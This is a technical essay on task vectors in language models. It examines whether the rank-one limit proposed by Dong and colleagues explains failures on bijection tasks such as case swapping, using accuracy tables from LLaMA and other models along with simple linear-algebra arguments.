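In a bijection task, the same matrix W has to turn x into y and y back into x. Suppose W has rank one and neither vector is zero. All outputs of W lie on one line through the origin. Since y = Wx and x = Wy are both outputs, they lie on that line, and y = cx for some number c. Then

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

so c is 1 or −1, and y is either x or −x. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy an item or reverse its sign, but it cannot swap two items that are related in any other way.

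Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). The matrix that swaps them has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its rank is two because its outputs can point in any direction in the plane. If the prompt contains both demonstrations, "a → A" and "A → a", each contributes one term, and the two terms add up to this matrix.

If we blend the two demonstrations with weights of one half each, the blended input and the blended output are both (½, ½), so every entry of W′ is ¼. The matrix then maps both "a" and "A" to (¼, ¼), which favours neither answer.

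The proof requires W to produce the exact vector, but a language model only has to give the right token the highest score. With weights of 1 and −1, W′ turns "a" into (−1, 1) and "A" into (1, −1). The higher entry is the right answer both times, so a rank-one matrix can solve this small task. This doesn't work with more letters. Every output of a rank-one matrix is a positive or negative multiple of one vector, so picking the highest score can give at most two different answers.

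### Tests on letters, translation and grammar

Dong and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B on each direction separately and then on both mixed together, with ten demonstrations. The first four columns of numbers in the table show accuracy with demonstrations, then with a task vector. The last column, calculated from their results, is half of the vector's average accuracy over the two separate directions.

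| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Mixed, demonstrations | Mixed, vector | Half the one-way average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and capital letters | 100 / 91% | 100 / 99% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| English and French | 83 / 84% | 82 / 70% | 54% | 35% | 39% |
| English and Italian | 84 / 78% | 82 / 74% | 70% | 47% | 38% |
| English and Spanish | 92 / 88% | 89 / 75% | 64% | 43% | 41% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99 / 95% | 100 / 97% | 80% | 41% | 48% |
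| Present and past | 98 / 91% | 99 / 96% | 52% | 33% | 47% |
| Present and past participle | 82 / 82% | 94 / 65% | 55% | 33% | 37% |
| Singular and plural | 88 / 78% | 94 / 89% | 76% | 51% | 42% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% | – |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% | – |

The clearest result is on letters. Given demonstrations, the model swaps case perfectly. A vector can carry either uppercasing or lowercasing alone, but on the task that mixes them, it produces the right answer little more than half the time. Dong and colleagues report that the patched model can find the right letter but fails to distinguish between capital and lowercase.

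The last column shows roughly how a vector would score if it encoded the pairs but not the direction, assuming half of the queries go each way. Both this prediction and the vector's actual score average 42 percent over the eight tasks. They differ by up to 14 points on individual tasks, but overall the vector seems to lose little besides the direction.

The row for present and past tense is a weak test. The model scores 52 percent with demonstrations, and a model that guessed the direction would get about 49, so there is hardly any ability for a vector to restore. Letters, "-ing" forms and plurals are better tests. All of these results come from one small model released in 2023.

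Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions. Dong and colleagues match copying to y = x and antonyms to y = −x, the two cases their proof allows. The match for antonyms is doubtful. Words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts, so "happy" and "sad" are likely to have fairly similar vectors, not opposite ones.

### What a score of 50 percent can mean

An overall score near 50 percent could come from different kinds of vectors. For example, the vector may blend "capitalize" and "make lowercase", so that the model splits its probability between the two outputs on every query. An experiment on a small transformer in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Setting the model's state to a weighted mix of task directions moved its predictions towards the same mix of the tasks' outputs. The blended copying vectors in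 *Everything Everywhere All at Once* had a similar effect.

Another possibility, as with the length rule, is that the vector's content depends on the dummy query. In a few-shot run, the model might attend more to demonstrations whose inputs match the query's case. A vector extracted after the dummy query "c →" would then contain "capitalize", and one extracted after "C →" would contain "make lowercase". With either vector, the model would answer about half of the test queries correctly.

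One could tell these apart by extracting vectors separately with lowercase and capital dummies, then reporting each vector's accuracy in both directions. A vector that encodes only its dummy's direction should do well in that direction and badly in the other, while a blend should score about 50 percent in both. Only the blend supports the conjecture. If the vector encodes only its dummy's direction, the model never puts the whole rule into the state at the final arrow, and the failure comes from extraction, not from any limit on what one vector can hold.

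### Adding more vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should do better. Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 13B. Their prompts contained up to four demonstrations, each with its own arrow, and ended with the query and its arrow. They compared patching only the final arrow with patching every arrow, using a vector from a separate ten-demonstration prompt each time. The table shows average accuracy on the bijection tasks.

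| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the final arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add between one and two points in every row, but this gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it only weakly supports the theory. The demonstrations also stay in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that several vectors could replace them.

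The theory may explain why the gain is so small. All the vectors come from prompts that mix the two directions, so they should be nearly identical, and adding near-copies of a rank-one matrix hardly raises its rank. A better test would make one vector from lowercase-to-capital demonstrations and another from capital-to-lowercase ones, then insert both into a prompt with no other demonstrations.

Comparing different rows gives the conjecture better support. Adding one vector has about the same effect as adding one demonstration. For example, the model scores 62.4 percent with two demonstrations and a vector, and 62.2 percent with three demonstrations. This does not hold on the ordinary grammar tasks, where a vector alone scores 85 percent and a single demonstration only 56. A vector that blends ten demonstrations may be clearer than any one of them, but then it is unclear what results would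 contradict the claim that a vector acts like one demonstration.

### Ordinary tasks also need a high rank

A more serious problem is that the rank argument would rule out tasks on which single vectors work. Capitalizing the alphabet takes 26 different answers, but a rank-one matrix can give only two when the highest-scoring answer is chosen. Yet one vector capitalizes letters with 91 percent accuracy. Naming capital cities and translating words into French need even more answers.

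Copying has the same problem. The proof shows that a rank-one matrix can copy one given letter, but copying all 26 would require a higher rank. Taken literally, then, the theory doesn't predict the vector's 98 percent on copying, even though Dong and colleagues count that result as a success for the theory.

The rank of a task also depends on what the model can already do without the vector. Suppose a model stores a letter's identity in some directions and its case in one other direction, c, of length one. To swap the case, it keeps the identity and reverses the case, which is the matrix

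W = I − 2ccᵀ

Here I is the matrix that copies its input unchanged, and the correction 2ccᵀ has rank one. If the model can already copy letters and the vector only has to supply the correction, swapping case is within the theory's limit. So the rank of the mapping does not convincingly explain the failure on letters.

### What the later layers add

A real model has already learned in pretraining which capital letter matches each lowercase letter, so the vector doesn't have to contain that mapping and only has to get the later layers to use it. How much those layers can do with the vector depends on where it is inserted.

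Adding a fixed vector after the last layer changes a given token's score by the same amount for every query. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on classification tasks, such a vector averaged 55.7 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for their matrix, which computes a different vector for each query.

A constant push of this kind can still do many ordinary tasks in principle. Say the query "a" makes both "a" and "A" likely. A push towards all capitals then gives "A", and the same push works for the other 25 letters. It cannot usually swap, though. Write r(a, A) for the score that the query "a" already gives to the answer "A", and p(A) for the push. To swap the pair, the model needs

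r(a, A) + p(A) > r(a, a) + p(a)

r(A, a) + p(a) > r(A, A) + p(A)

Adding the two lines cancels the pushes and leaves r(a, A) + r(A, a) > r(a, a) + r(A, A). So the swap works only if the model already scores the other letter higher than the query itself, on average over the two queries. This seems unlikely for letters but more plausible for antonyms, because "hot" often makes "cold" likely even without a task vector.

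This account fits the bijection results better than the explanation based on rank does, since it allows capitalizing, copying and perhaps antonyms but rules out most swaps. It is still only a guess about LLaMA 7B, where the vector is added at a middle layer. Yang and colleagues' results for trained vectors are compatible with it. They found that a vector's effect passes through the transformer's layers in a largely linear way, even though the layers are nonlinear. The layers mostly rotate vectors added early towards directions that favour the relevant answers, and mostly scale those added later.

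Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector does more than shift a word's representation by a constant offset. A single function vector makes a model produce antonyms in both directions, which no constant offset v could do, because w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w together require v to be zero. They also found that function vectors have almost no effect in the last layers, and concluded that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in the middle of the model. The lack of effect in late layers is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a vector that needs a linear rotation before it can affect the output would also fail there.

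Their results on cycles are more convincing. They extracted one vector for "next item" and another for "previous item" from demonstrations that mixed days, months, letters, numbers and Roman numerals. Both vectors raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and in all sizes of Llama 2. With the "next" vector, GPT-J correctly gave "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without it, the model repeated the query. A constant push could not do both tasks for all seven days, because the pushes cancel when we add up the scores around the cycle, as they did for the swap. That leaves the model's existing preferences, which can favour "next" or "previous" but not both.

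So a vector can change what the later layers do with a query, and in principle this is enough for a rule with two cases. Let q be 1 for a capital letter and 0 for a lowercase one, and let the vector contain a number t that is 1 for "swap" and 0 for "copy". The case of the answer is then

q + t − 2 max(0, q + t − 1)

When t = 1, the case flips, so a capital gives 0 and a lowercase letter gives 1, and when t = 0, the case stays the same. One nonlinear step handles both directions, and the vector only has to set t. It is not known whether LLaMA 7B has such a step or whether the extracted vector sets t correctly. Training a vector on correct answers to the mixed task would help answer both questions.

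Another useful test would mix two rules that don't oppose each other, such as giving the capital for a country and the past tense for a verb. A rank-one matrix could not do this either, but a constant push towards both capital cities and past-tense verbs might, because "Japan" has no past tense and "walk" has no capital. If single vectors did well on this mixture but still failed to swap case, the cause of the failure would be the conflict between the rules rather than the number of rules.

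### Does the argument extend to reversal, sorting and counting?

Dong and colleagues did not test these tasks. The experiments of Xiong and colleagues suggest that rank is not what makes reversal hard, although reversal seems to fit Dong and colleagues' proof. Reversing a list twice gives back the original, so each list and its reversal form a swap. A vector with 40 entries, one for each combination of position and letter, can represent a sequence of five letters between *a* and *h*. Capitalizing the sequence maps each entry to the matching capital, and reversing it maps each entry to the mirrored position. Both take a matrix of rank 40, yet a task vector works well on Uppercase and mostly fails on Reverse.

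Counting is even harder to reconcile with the theory. If the model has a direction that separates colours from other words, it can count the colours in a list by adding up each word's component along that direction. The result is one number, so the mapping has rank one. Yet single vectors fail at this task and succeed at naming capital cities, which needs a much higher rank. The theory doesn't cover sorting, because no matrix can sort every list of numbers.

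The broader idea that one vector cannot hold different rules for different inputs doesn't depend on rank and might still apply. To sort, the model has to choose each item by comparing it with the others. To count colours, it has to add one for some words and nothing for the rest. Reversal fits this idea poorly because it reorders every list the same way, whatever the items are.

Of these tasks, Deduplicate best tests whether one vector can carry a rule that treats inputs differently, because the model must write a letter if it is new and skip it if it has already appeared. In Qwen3 8B, a function vector did much better on Deduplicate than on Reverse. If treating inputs differently were the difficulty, Deduplicate should have been the harder task. Results from the two Llama models don't help answer the question, because function vectors failed on both tasks.
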